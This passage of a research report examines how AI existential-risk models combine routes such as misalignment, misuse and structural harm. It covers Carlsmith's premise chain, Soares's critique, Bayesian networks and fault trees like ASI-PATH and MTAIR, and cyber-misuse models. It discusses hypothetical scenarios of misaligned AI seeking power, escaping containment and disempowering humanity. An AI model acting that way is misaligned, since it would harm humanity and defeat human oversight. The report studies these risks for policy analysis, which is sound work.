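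If new evidence raises the timelines premise from 65% to 90%, misalignment risk rises to 7.1%, misuse risk rises to 7.2%, and total risk rises from 9.8% to 13.6%. A modeler who updated only the misalignment chain would get a total of about 12%. The dependence between the routes also weakens, because the shared premises now hold in 72% of futures and the overlap is only 1.4 times what it would be if the routes were independent. Part of the dependence between AI risks comes from shared uncertainty about whether powerful AI will arrive. This part shrinks as arrival becomes more likely, and the shared premises would create no dependence if both were certain.

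Shared premises are also valuable targets for policy. With the original figures, halving the probability of strong incentives would halve both risks and lower the total from 9.8% to 4.9%. Blocking misuse completely would lower it to 5.1%.

### What blocking another route does to the premises

Shared premises are only one reason an intervention against one route can affect another. For example, a government might block misuse by restricting the strongest systems to a few licensed companies. Fewer reckless actors would then be able to deploy a misaligned system, so the probability of high-impact failures might fall.

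But blocking misuse could also raise the misalignment risk. Carlsmith gives a 35% chance that high-impact failures won't happen, partly because he expects smaller incidents, or "warning shots", to prompt people to respond. An anonymous reviewer pointed out that these warnings might come from human misuse, and objected that the framing neglected correlations between misuse and misalignment catastrophes. A society with no misuse might get fewer warnings. If the probability of high-impact failures rose from 65% to 75% as a result, and that of disempowerment from 40% to 45%, the misalignment risk would increase from 5.1% to 6.7%. This would cancel about a third of the benefit from blocking misuse in the example above.

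Small changes to several premises can also have a large combined effect. If a treaty ended racing between developers, it might reduce the probability of each of the four premises from incentives to disempowerment by a tenth of its value. The misalignment risk would then fall by about a third, to 3.4%. Adjusting only one premise would lower it by a tenth.

A modeler cannot derive these adjustments from the chain. Its conditional probabilities describe what to expect after learning that the earlier premises are true, but the audit requires a forecast of how people and companies would react to an intervention. The modeler should at least decide whether each premise's probability would rise, fall or stay the same. A modeler who leaves them all the same is assuming that blocking one route does not affect the others.

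### How the result enters the total

A modeler can report the result of a premise chain by itself, add it to estimates for other routes, or multiply the chances of surviving each route. Carlsmith reports his by itself. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, gave 30% for the six premises and about 35–40% for any existential catastrophe that involves AI. The difference of 5–10 points counts only catastrophes outside the six premises, including some from misaligned power-seeking. It leaves out futures in which the six premises hold and misuse would also have led to catastrophe, so it shouldn't be used as the route probability for misuse and structural harm. Misuse could have a route probability of 20% and still add only a few points to the total.

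Adding chains is correct if they exclude each other. *The Economics of p(doom)* has a simple example of how to ensure this. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment as

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance of transformative AI and p₂ the chance that it takes over. After a takeover, a good outcome requires the AI to be both well aligned and corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction. The probability of this is (1 − p₃)(1 − p₄). Doom can therefore follow from a failure of either property. The factor (1 − p₃) limits the second path to cases without the first failure, so no future is counted twice. If all four probabilities were 50%, the formula would give 18.75%, compared with 25% without that factor.

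Separately written chains rarely have such a factor. In the worked example above, adding the two risks gives a total risk of 10.3%, multiplying the survival chances gives 10.1% and accounting for the shared premises gives 9.8%. The totals are close because the risks are small.

A modeler can't tell what an intervention would achieve from a sum of probabilities, even a valid one. Sienicki and Sienicki divide existential outcomes into those that occur with a specified large-scale catastrophe and those that occur without it, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human control. The two probabilities add up to the total, so leaving out the second means assuming it is zero. But they caution that the causes behind the two groups may still interact. Preventing the catastrophe could cause some futures to end in gradual disempowerment instead of saving them.

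### Substitutes within a chain, complements between chains

Interventions on different premises of the same chain are substitutes, because making any one premise false is enough to stop the catastrophe. Protections against different routes are usually complements, because safety requires protection against every route. The difference is illustrated in the worked example, which gives all reductions in percentage points of total risk.

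| Pair of interventions | First alone | Second alone | Sum | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve alignment difficulty; halve disempowerment | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Block misalignment; block misuse | 4.6 | 4.7 | 9.3 | 9.8 |

Halving alignment difficulty leaves less misalignment risk for the other intervention to reduce, so together they reduce risk by less than the sum of their separate effects. Blocking both routes reduces risk by more than the sum of blocking each alone, as in the earlier example of 20% and 10%, because some futures are safe only if both are blocked.

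If two teams each report their risk reduction as if the other had done nothing, adding the two figures will overstate their combined effect when they work on different premises of the misalignment chain, and will usually understate it when they block different routes. Interventions on a premise that two routes share don't fit neatly into either group, because they reduce the risk from both routes at once.

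*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts events that kill all or almost all humans by whether someone intended to kill. Intentional killing by states, institutions, individuals and AI itself makes up four pathways, and unintended killing is the fifth. Critch and Tsimerman call it tautological that human survival requires preventing all five. This is true whether the pathways overlap or exclude each other, so it doesn't show that the protections are complements. If the pathways are mutually exclusive, preventing one reduces total risk by the same number of percentage points whether or not the other four are prevented.

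### Whether survival should be the chain

The researcher Nate Soares argues that Carlsmith applied the multiplication to the wrong side. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares says that forecasters who try to seem reasonably uncertain tend to give each premise a probability of around 50%. Multiplying six such premises gives about 1.6%, and multiplying three gives about 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% falls between these values, which made Soares worry that it mostly reflects the format.

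Carlsmith anticipated part of this criticism. He warns in his report that people may not fully imagine that the earlier premises are true, and may avoid very high probabilities, so adding premises lowers the product. He included a version with three premises (65%, 35% and 20%), which also comes to about 5%. He also restated the argument in terms of survival, but in that version humanity is safe if any one premise is false. Soares objected that this keeps the same bias, because forecasters who give each step 50% will find survival almost certain.

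According to Soares, survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. In his example, it requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a research culture that handles alignment competently. If these conditions have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, humanity has a 22.5% chance of surviving until 2070, so the risk is 77.5%. Soares stressed that these weren't his own numbers. For Carlsmith's three-premise version, he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to a risk of about 77%.

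Carlsmith's six premises are together sufficient for catastrophe, so their product is a minimum for the risk. Soares multiplies three conditions that are supposed to be necessary for survival, which gives a maximum for the chance of surviving. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith doubts that all three are necessary, since humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a less competent research community might solve an easy problem. If humanity always survived with all three conditions and had a 30% chance otherwise, the risk in Soares's illustration would fall from 77.5% to about 54%.

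Lifland makes the related objection that Carlsmith's framing leads readers to ask whether some particular system will take over, and so to underestimate how hard it is to stop every actor who could build one. He compares the problem to a board game, where players aim for positions from which they are likely to win. For AI, such a position would be a stable state in which no actor deploys a system that disempowers humanity.

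Carlsmith agreed that reaching such a state was important, but said that aiming for a good future more broadly would bring in many other subjects, including misuse of aligned systems and risks unrelated to AI. Leaving those subjects out was reasonable for a report about one route. Lifland's framing has an advantage for a model of several routes because it requires the modeler to consider what would keep humanity safe from all of them. Soares's illustration doesn't require this, since its three conditions concern only misalignment.

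Carlsmith's main reply on many-step arguments is that some claims do require many things to be true. A prediction that someone will win the lottery and then get struck by lightning while a shark eats them should have a low probability, and compressing it into one step would hide why. He thinks a good chain should reflect how many separate conditions an argument has. If a common driver links several premises, the modeler should make it a premise of its own and estimate the other probabilities both with and without it. He also doubts that scenarios outside his premises make up more than about half of the risk from power-seeking AI.

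Carlsmith suggested that rapid AI progress and general civilizational incompetence could each make several premises more likely together. But he saw little reason why the technical difficulty of alignment should depend on when powerful AI arrives or how well society responds. Those premises might be correlated mainly because a forecaster is unsure whether a pessimistic view of the whole subject is right. A joint probability should include correlation from both shared causes and the forecaster's uncertainty, but only shared causes give policymakers something to change, such as how well a government responds to warning shots.

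Soares is probably right that the format can bias estimates, but it doesn't force people towards 1.6%. Using the same six premises, reviewer David Thorstad reached about 0.00002% and Soares about 69%. The format may still have lowered some of these estimates, and one way to check is to compare them with direct estimates.

### Multiplied premises and direct estimates

Almost all of the reviewers gave an overall probability within about one percentage point of the product of their premise probabilities. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because many of them may have calculated one from the other. The clearest exception was Daniel Kokotajlo, whose premise probabilities multiply to 44% but who gave 65% overall.

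Good Judgment, a forecasting company, put the same premises to superforecasters. They worked alone in 2022, then later discussed the questions as a group and updated their answers. The table compares some of the products with the overall estimates.

| Forecaster | Product of the premises | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 65% |
| Superforecaster, AI expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% |
| Superforecaster, AI expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% |
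| Superforecaster, non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Superforecaster, non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% |
| Superforecasters' group median, May 2023 | 0.2% | 1% |

The group's medians for the six premises were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. Their product is about a fifth of the group's overall estimate, but this doesn't show that any individual was inconsistent. Suppose three people assign two premises probabilities of 20% and 100%, 100% and 20%, and 20% and 20%. The median for each premise is 20%, and the medians multiply to 4%. But the individual products are 20%, 20% and 4%, so the median product is 20%, five times as high, even though each person multiplied correctly.

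The gaps for individuals need another explanation. Experts 4 and 9 gave overall estimates of 5% and 15%, the same as their probabilities for disempowerment. They may have answered the disempowerment question without assuming that the earlier premises were true, which would make their products far too low. This would be a version of the problem Carlsmith warned about. Non-expert 6's product was higher than their overall estimate, so multiplication doesn't always produce the lower number.

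A gap can also come from catastrophes outside the premises, which could explain part of Kokotajlo's gap, although he also worried about the bias that Soares described. It should not explain the superforecasters' gaps, because their overall question covered only futures in which all six premises were true. In separate forecasts, they gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance that loss of control would lead to existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these imply a risk of 2.4%, but this figure is not directly comparable because it covers a much longer period and uses a different definition of the technology.

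The separate premises are still useful for finding where forecasters disagree. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 42% up to and including the alignment difficulty premise, twice Carlsmith's 21%, but to only 0.5% once disempowerment is included, about a tenth of his 5.4%. The superforecasters were therefore more confident that dangerous systems would be possible and tempting to deploy, but much less convinced that these systems would cause enormous damage and disempower humanity. Those later steps depend heavily on warning shots, competition and society's ability to respond, which are also the factors most likely to change when someone blocks another route.

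Neither a gap nor a close match shows how much the routes overlap, because the product and the direct estimate both concern misalignment alone.

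## Reading the links between routes in a Bayesian network or fault tree

A Bayesian network or fault tree can represent several routes in a single graph, unlike a premise chain for one route. A fault tree starts with an unwanted outcome at the top and branches down into the events that could cause it. The branches meet at logic gates. An AND gate requires every event directly below it to occur, and an OR gate requires at least one.

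A graph with all the routes in it may still leave out the dependence between them. To find out what a model assumes, a reader can take these steps:

1. Find the node for each route and check what it measures.
2. Trace the paths that connect the routes, either through a common driver or along an arrow from one route to another.
3. Read the rule at the node that combines the routes.
4. Change one node, as an intervention would, and recalculate the total.

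### Paths between routes

A common driver, such as competitive pressure, links routes through arrows to two or more of them. One route can also be linked to another by an arrow, or by a chain of arrows through other nodes. For example, a misaligned system that escapes its developer's control might become available to criminals, which would justify an arrow from misalignment to misuse. If a graph has neither kind of link between two routes, they are independent in the model, even if the modeler never considered whether they should be.

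Both routes also have arrows into the catastrophe node, but these arrows make the routes dependent only once someone knows whether a catastrophe happened. Suppose misalignment and misuse are independent, with probabilities of 20% and 10%. Learning that a catastrophe occurred raises the probability of misalignment from 20% to 71%. Also learning that misuse would have caused a catastrophe brings it back to 20%, because misuse is enough to explain the event.

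### The rule that combines the routes

If each route node means "this route would lead to catastrophe if no other route did so first," the correct rule at the catastrophe node is a plain OR, whether or not the routes are independent. A modeler who calculates the total risk by multiplying the chances of surviving each route, however, is assuming that the routes are independent.

Many graphs have nodes for earlier events instead, such as an attempted takeover by a misaligned system or an attack with an AI-designed weapon. These events may or may not end in catastrophe. A common rule for such cases is the noisy-OR, which gives each cause its own chance of producing the effect. If both causes are present, then

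P(catastrophe) = 1 − (1 − w₀)(1 − w₁)(1 − w₂)

where w₁ and w₂ are the chances that each cause would lead to catastrophe alone, and w₀, called the leak, covers causes outside the graph. If a cause is absent, its factor drops out. With a 50% chance that the takeover succeeds, a 40% chance that the attack becomes a catastrophe and no leak, the two together give 70%.

The noisy-OR assumes that whatever stops one cause is independent of whatever stops another. The causes themselves don't have to occur independently, so a common driver can still make takeovers and attacks likely in the same futures. In this example, the assumption fails if both outcomes depend on the same emergency response. If any response good enough to stop the takeover would also stop the attack, the chance of catastrophe is only 50%. If dealing with one left nobody to deal with the other, it could be well above 70%.

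Modelers use the noisy-OR because it requires few numbers. A node with ten yes-or-no causes requires ten probabilities and a leak, compared with 1,024 rows in a full table. But only a full table can represent every kind of interaction. Under a noisy-OR, adding a cause never lowers the risk, so it can't represent the argument that a would-be dictator needs an obedient system. It also can't represent strong reinforcement. In the earlier example, racing and staff cuts each raised the risk from 10% to 30% on their own, and together they raised it to 60%. A noisy-OR that matches the 10% and 30% figures gives about 46% for both together.

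### A common driver and a direct arrow with the same probabilities

Suppose competitive pressure is high in half of all futures. High pressure raises the chance of catastrophe through misalignment from 10% to 30% and through misuse from 5% to 15%, so the average chances are 20% and 10%. At a given level of pressure, the routes are independent. Both would lead to catastrophe in 4.5% of the high-pressure futures and 0.5% of the others, or 2.5% of all futures. Total risk is therefore 20% + 10% − 2.5% = 27.5%.

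Blocking misalignment leaves the 10% risk from misuse, because pressure is still high in half of all futures. Removing the pressure lowers the risk in every future to 10% from misalignment and 5% from misuse, for a total of 14.5%. In this example, removing the pressure reduces the risk more than blocking misuse, which leaves 20%, but less than blocking misalignment.

Another modeler could leave out the node for competitive pressure and draw an arrow from misalignment to misuse. In this graph, misuse has a probability of 12.5% when misalignment would lead to catastrophe and 9.4% when it wouldn't. This gives the same joint probabilities as before, including the 2.5% overlap. But if someone blocks misalignment, misuse has the lower probability in every case, so the remaining risk is 9.4%. A third modeler could reverse the arrow and again match every joint probability.

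| Graph | Total risk | After blocking misalignment | After blocking misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common driver | 27.5% | 10% | 20% |
| Arrow from misalignment to misuse | 27.5% | 9.4% | 20% |
| Arrow from misuse to misalignment | 27.5% | 10% | 19.4% |

The differences are small because the routes in this example are only weakly dependent. If they overlapped in 8% of futures instead of 2.5%, blocking misalignment would leave a 10% risk if the routes shared a common driver, but only 2.5% if the graph had an arrow from misalignment to misuse. The joint probabilities cannot show which graph is right, so the modeler needs a reason to think that one route contributes to the other.

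### Conditioning and intervening

Conditioning means updating a probability after learning something. In the graph with the common driver, learning that misalignment would not lead to catastrophe is evidence that competitive pressure is low. The probability of high pressure falls from 50% to about 44%, and the misuse probability from 10% to 9.4%. The graph with the direct arrow also gives 9.4%, because conditioning depends only on the joint probabilities, which are the same in both graphs.

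Intervening means changing a variable from outside. To calculate the effect, the modeler deletes all arrows into that variable, sets its value and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. Solving alignment by technical means would provide no evidence about competitive pressure, so the probability of misuse stays at 10%. Judea Pearl, who formalized Bayesian networks, also developed do-calculus, a set of rules for predicting the effects of interventions.

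Users can easily confuse observing that misalignment is absent with preventing it, because software for Bayesian networks lets them enter evidence and see how every other probability changes. A user might enter "no misalignment" as evidence and take the result as the benefit of alignment research. If the 8% overlap between misalignment and misuse comes from a common driver, the software would show the probability of misuse falling from 10% to 2.5%, even though alignment research would not prevent any misuse catastrophes.

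Jackson and colleagues conclude from their workshop that different policy questions may need different models. Deciding whether an AI system has crossed a risk threshold requires a model that is clear about the area around the threshold. This decision mostly involves conditioning, which here means estimating the risk given the latest test results. Choosing between safety measures requires predicting the effect of an intervention, so the model must get the causal pathways right.

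Some policies affect more than one node. For example, licensing the strongest AI systems might affect both misuse and misalignment. Influence diagrams represent this by adding decision nodes to a Bayesian network, with an arrow from each decision to every node it affects.

### Graphs built around a takeover

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, combined a fault tree with an influence diagram. Their model, ASI-PATH, concerns an AI that improves itself until it is far more intelligent than humans and able to dominate the world. A catastrophe requires six conditions:

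- such a superintelligence is possible
- someone builds the "seed" AI that becomes one
- containment fails
- human attempts to make its goals safe fail
- it doesn't make its own goals safe
- nothing deters it from acting on them

The top of the tree therefore covers only one kind of catastrophe. A disaster that people caused with a less capable AI would fall outside the model. Someone who deliberately built a dangerous superintelligence could enter the model only by helping to satisfy one of the six conditions. Barrett and Baum also assume, for the purposes of the paper, that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe, which leaves out much of the structural route. They mention a race between AI projects as a possible reason to launch early, but competition isn't one of the six conditions. They assign no probabilities, so ASI-PATH doesn't quantify any interaction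 between routes.

The tree does show how common drivers work within a single route. Arrows run from review boards for risky research to every way of building a seed AI and to whether developers use containment at all. If the boards cut the probabilities of a seed AI and of failed containment each by a fifth, and nothing else changed, the risk would fall by 36%.

The date of the seed AI could be another driver, with opposite effects on two of the conditions. Barrett and Baum suggest that an early seed AI might take off more slowly and be easier to contain, but would leave less time to make its goals safe. Suppose an early seed AI has a 30% chance of escaping containment and a 70% chance of having unsafe goals, and these chances are swapped for a late one. If both dates are equally likely, each failure has an average probability of 50%. Multiplying the averages gives a 25% chance of both failures,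 but the correct figure is 21%.

ASI-PATH also shows why the rule at each node needs careful reading. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on the AI's takeoff fail or if containment of the resulting superintelligence fails, but they then explain this as a case where the AI takes off and nobody contains it. If the two failures are independent and each has a 50% probability, the probability that containment fails is 75% under the first wording (an OR gate) and 25% under the second (an AND gate).

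*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) has a broader scope. It lays out hypotheses and disagreements about advanced AI, from the technologies that might produce it to the ways people might lose control, and describes software that can accept probability estimates for them. *Modeling failure modes of high level machine intelligence*, which covers the final part of the project's graph, includes all three routes.

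In that part of the graph, a takeover catastrophe requires the leading AI project to have harmful aims and to gain a decisive advantage, meaning enough power to neutralize any opposition. The harmful aims can come from a misaligned AI or, if the AI is technically aligned, from the people who direct it. The post calls the second case existential misuse. If the project doesn't gain a decisive advantage, the graph has three other routes to loss of control. Two of them require misaligned AI. The third, "Extreme Moloch," is a structural route in which AI helps people and groups pursue what they want, but competition between them destroys most of what they value.

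The graph makes misuse and misalignment mutually exclusive within a takeover, because misuse requires an aligned AI. For example, suppose a project gains a decisive advantage in 50% of futures. In 40% of those its AI is misaligned, and in 20% the people in charge have harmful aims, whether or not the AI is aligned. Misaligned AI then causes a catastrophe in 20% of all futures and misuse in 6%. These cause shares add up to 26%, but solving alignment would lower the total by 16 points instead of 20, because misuse would rise from 6% to 10%. This assumes that alignment doesn't change how often projects gain an advantage. It might in the MTAIR graph, where an AI can seek influence either for its own purposes or because it was ordered to.

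Takeover and the other forms of lost control are mutually exclusive too. Suppose 40% of futures contain a decisive advantage and half of those end in catastrophe, as do 20% of the remaining futures, for a total risk of 32%. If a treaty prevented any group from gaining such an advantage, the 40% of futures it affects would then face the other dangers. If their risk is also 20%, the total risk would be 20%, not the 12% left after deleting the takeover branch.

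The two branches share several drivers. Misaligned AI can contribute to a takeover or to two of the other outcomes. Faster economic growth makes it more likely that one project dominates and that society becomes dependent on AI, a dependence that the two other outcomes probably require. The graph has much of the structure needed to represent dependence between routes, but the post gives no probabilities, so it doesn't quantify these connections.

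An arrow in the MTAIR graph indicates that information about one variable changes the estimate for another, whether or not the first causes the second. That is enough to condition one variable on another but not to predict the effect of a policy, so anyone who adds numbers to the graph has to check what each arrow means. The project's developers acknowledge that this part of their model is too black-and-white and leaves out worlds where some advanced systems are aligned and others are not. Misuse and misalignment are most likely to overlap in those worlds.

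### Numbers for a single route

Later work within MTAIR added probabilities, but only for misalignment. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, by Martin, Chrisman and Englander, turned Carlsmith's six premises into an interactive model. Users can enter their own probabilities or select those of Carlsmith's reviewers, whose median estimate of existential catastrophe is 9.15%. The model doesn't estimate how misuse or structural harm would change the risk from misaligned AI.

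The model also represents disagreement between the reviewers. For each premise, it fits a probability distribution to their answers, and then it samples the six premises independently. Martin, Chrisman and Englander acknowledge that the answers are probably correlated. They give the formula that shows why this matters:

average of xy = (average of x) × (average of y) + covariance of x and y

Suppose one reviewer gives two premises 20% each and another gives them 80% each. The average for each premise is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. Multiplying each reviewer's own answers first gives 4% and 64%, which average 34%. Treating the answers as independent leaves out the nine percentage points that come from one reviewer being pessimistic about both premises.

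The same formula applies to the overlap between routes. In the worked example, the route probabilities are 30% and 15% under high pressure and 10% and 5% otherwise. Their covariance is 0.5 percentage points, which is the difference between the true overlap of 2.5% and the 2% expected under independence.

Uncertainty about the inputs can also make a median misleading. Martin, Chrisman and Englander started from Carlsmith's figures and found that adding more uncertainty lowered the median from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly changed. They argue that the mean is the relevant figure for the probability of catastrophe. Someone who combines routes using the medians of distributions like this one will usually underestimate the total.

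Their final estimate is a weighted average of the six-premise result and broader arguments, such as the worry that humans could lose their place as the most powerful species. Averaging makes sense for competing estimates of the same event, but not for combining routes. If the risk is 20% from misalignment and 10% from misuse, the average is 15%, which is lower than the risk from misalignment alone.

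Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, used language models to convert written arguments into Bayesian networks, extracting first an argument's structure and then its probabilities. Meyer tested the system on Carlsmith's argument and reports that it reduced weeks of manual work to minutes, but describes the extraction as imperfect and its validation as preliminary.

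A network that faithfully reproduces Carlsmith's argument will also leave out misuse, because he excluded it from his final event. Extracting networks from separate papers on misalignment and misuse would produce two graphs, with arrows between them only if one of the papers discussed the connection. Automation could make arguments about a single route much easier to compare, but someone would still need to specify the dependence between routes.

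### Shared indicators in the cyber models

The most detailed numbers in these models are about misuse. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the research organization SaferAI, models nine types of cyberattack. Each model estimates expected annual damage from the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. For seven of the nine attack types, the estimate was higher with the best AI systems of the time than with little or no AI.

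All nine models cover only misuse, so they do not quantify how misuse interacts with misalignment or structural harm. But they show how one measurement can inform several models. Experts estimated how each risk factor would change as AI systems scored higher on Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of hacking ability, so a higher score can raise the estimates for many kinds of attack at once. A misalignment model could use a measure of general capability in the same way, which would connect it to the misuse models.

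But a benchmark score is only an indicator of capability, which is the driver. Training an AI system to fail Cybench would lower its score without making it less useful to attackers who ask for help with something else. Modelers can therefore condition on the score, but an intervention has to change the capability itself or attackers' access to it.

Murray and colleagues broke each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. If experts judge each step without assuming that the earlier ones succeeded, multiplying their estimates is valid only if the steps are independent at a given benchmark score.

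Assuming that the steps of an attack are independent can cause a large error when attackers differ in skill. Suppose an attack has five steps, and half of the attackers complete each step 95% of the time while the other half complete it 65% of the time. The average success rate is 80% per step, and multiplying this rate across the five steps gives a 33% chance that the attack succeeds. The true average is 44%, because the skilled attackers tend to succeed at every step.

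The SaferAI team preserved one kind of dependence when it combined the experts' answers. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one of the attack types, then revised them after discussing their disagreements. The team also used language models as simulated experts to cover all nine types. For each expert, the simulation drew values for all the risk factors together before the team pooled the results, so one expert's high estimate for the number of attackers stayed with that expert's high estimate for damage. For the two reviewers who gave 20% and 80%, this method would give the correct average of 34%.

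Because the SaferAI models estimate expected damage, a modeler can add the results for different attack types without knowing how they depend on each other, as long as no loss is counted twice. But the chance of an exceptionally bad year depends on whether the attacks increase together. The sum also doesn't show what would happen if someone blocked one type of attack, since criminals might switch to another. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

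*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to decide when the cyber risk from an AI system has become intolerable. Its case study is phishing, in which attackers trick people into revealing passwords or other information. One possible node is the quality of the malicious material an AI system can produce, with a probability for each level. The network can update these probabilities as companies test new systems or new attacks come to light.

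The proposal combines opinions with data by treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of observed cases. Suppose an expert thinks that 30% of one kind of attack succeed, and the modeler gives this estimate the weight of 20 cases. If 40 real attacks then occur and half succeed, the updated estimate is 43%. The expert's opinion matters less as more data arrives.

This proposal is about cyber misuse, so it doesn't estimate how misuse interacts with the other routes either. Jackson and colleagues expect researchers to begin with small or medium-sized networks, and leave open whether each class of threshold should have its own network or many should share a large one. The choice affects dependence, because the results of separate networks that both include AI capability wouldn't be independent, as with premise chains that share a premise. The modeler would have to update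 the networks together and couldn't multiply their results.

### Feedback loops

Standard Bayesian networks cannot contain loops. This seriously limits their use for the structural route, where harm often grows through feedback, as when a race weakens safeguards, which in turn intensifies the race.

Modelers usually handle feedback between variables with a dynamic Bayesian network, which has a separate copy of each variable for each period. For example, competition this year affects safeguards this year, which affect competition next year. The graph has no loop because the arrows between periods only point forward in time.

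For example, suppose there is a 50% chance that developers race in the first year. In any year, the chance of weak safeguards is 70% if there is a race and 20% if there isn't. The chance of a race the following year is 90% if safeguards are weak and 30% if they are strong. The table gives the probability of weak safeguards.

| Policy | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 45% | 48.5% | 49.6% |
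| No race in year 1 | 20% | 41% | 47.3% |
| No race in any year | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A graph for a single year would show that preventing a race lowers the probability of weak safeguards by 25 percentage points. If the policy lasts only a year, the graph overestimates its long-term effect, which shrinks to 7.5 points in the second year and about 2 in the third because developers start racing again. If the policy is permanent, the graph underestimates its long-term effect, which grows to nearly 30 points by the third year because the policy also prevents the feedback that would have made races more common.

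A dynamic network can also separate cause shares from route probabilities. The modeler calculates cause shares by stopping each simulated future at its first catastrophe and recording which route caused it. To estimate the effect of blocking misuse, the modeler sets misuse to zero in every year and reruns the simulation. Some futures that previously ended in a misuse catastrophe will then last long enough for misalignment to cause one.

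The main drawback is the extra numbers. The example needs only five because its probabilities stay the same every year. If they could change each year, a ten-year model would need 39, and there would be little evidence for most of them. The length of each period also matters because a yearly model can't represent rivals that respond to each other within weeks. Jackson and colleagues consider time-indexed nodes feasible but warn that these nodes add many parameters and much uncertainty. The alternatives they mention are updating a static model frequently or simulating the individual actors and their interactions.

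Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) note in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that AI systems, like nuclear control systems, can have complex feedback loops and cascading failures. But an AI system can also develop new ways to fail that nobody included in the model. They compare the problem to modeling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. A dynamic network does not solve this problem, because it repeats the same variables each year and so has no node for a new path to catastrophe. A modeler can reserve some probability for unknown causes, using the leak in a noisy-OR, for example, but has no basis for estimating how those causes depend on the known routes.

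Networks can still be useful, and Jackson and colleagues report that Wisakanto and her co-authors see them as a possible addition to their own method. That method places likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because there is too little data for exact probabilities. Bands that wide would hide the difference between 10% and 9.4% in the worked example, and might also hide the difference between 10% and 2.5%.

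## Asking experts for conditional probabilities across routes

No record of past AI catastrophes exists, so the probabilities connecting routes in a network usually come from experts. How much their answers reveal depends on the question. The table shows what an expert would answer if they accepted the running example's probabilities and the Clayton overlap of 3.5 points, which corresponds to σ = 0.5.

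| Question | Answer | What it reveals about dependence |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is each route to lead to catastrophe if no other route does so first? | 20% and 10% | Nothing by itself |
| How likely is a catastrophe by either route? | 26.5% | The overlap, once the separate probabilities are known |
| How likely is it that both routes would lead to catastrophe? | 3.5% | The overlap directly |
| If misuse would lead to catastrophe, how likely is it that misalignment would too? | 35% | The overlap, after multiplying by 10% |
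| How much risk would remain if someone blocked misuse? | 20% | The benefit of blocking misuse, once the total is known |
| Given a catastrophe, how likely is it that misuse caused it? | 25–38% | Only a cause share |

The last answer is 38% if misuse always strikes first and 25% if misalignment does, although the overlap is 3.5 points in both cases.

The total and the conditional probability are equally informative in principle, but people tend to give round numbers, and rounding distorts the total far more. Rounding 26.5% to 25% changes the implied σ from 0.5 to about 0.29. An expert who believes the routes are independent would give a total of 28%, but rounding it to 30% would imply that the routes are mutually exclusive. Rounding the conditional probability from 35% to 40% changes the overlap by only half a percentage point, because the modeler multiplies it by the 10% chance of misuse.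 For the same reason, it is better to condition on the rarer route. The modeler can check the answer by also asking for the reverse conditional probability, since both should imply the same overlap (35% of 10% and 17.5% of 20% are both 3.5 points).

Policymakers most need an answer to the question about remaining risk, which can also reveal beliefs that the other questions miss. Suppose the expert gives misalignment a probability of 20% but expects a risk of 22% to remain after a government blocks misuse. The expert must then think that blocking misuse would make misalignment more dangerous, perhaps because society would get fewer warnings. Overlap between the two routes would not explain the extra two points.

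### A survey of which scenario caused the catastrophe

The best-known survey comparing AI risk scenarios, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), used the last question in the table. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked 135 AI safety and governance researchers to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability of several scenarios. Of these researchers, 75 responded.

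Three of the five scenarios involve misaligned AI: one hostile system that quickly becomes able to dominate the world, many systems that accidentally learned to seek influence, and systems that pursue easily measured goals instead of what people care about. The fourth is a war between humans that would not have become catastrophic without AI, and the fifth is deliberate misuse of AI outside such a war. The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of these scenarios and 20% for an additional "other scenarios" option.

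It isn't clear whether each person's answers had to add up to 100%. A summary in the *Alignment Newsletter* describes respondents as allocating probabilities across the scenarios, which suggests that they did, but no such rule appears in the published results. The medians add up to between 70% and 82.5%, but this doesn't settle the question, because medians don't have to add up to 100% even when every individual's answers do. For example, the median total for the three misalignment scenarios was 50%, although their separate medians add up to at most 37.5%.

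Means are more useful here because they would add up to 100% if everyone answered every question and each person's answers added up to 100%. The means were between 15% and 18% for the five scenarios and 25% for "other," so their sum is between 100% and 115%. Any excess over 100% could come from respondents counting some futures under two scenarios. It could also come from missing answers. The survey asked people to skip any scenario they had considered for less than an hour, so each mean may cover a different group.

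The survey's wording removed some of the overlap between scenarios, because the scenario about easily measured goals excluded cases in which either of the other misalignment scenarios also occurred. In the discussion below *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, one of the three researchers called the scenarios' mutual exclusivity a limitation. They also explained that the survey was meant to find out what respondents thought had gone wrong and was not about interventions.

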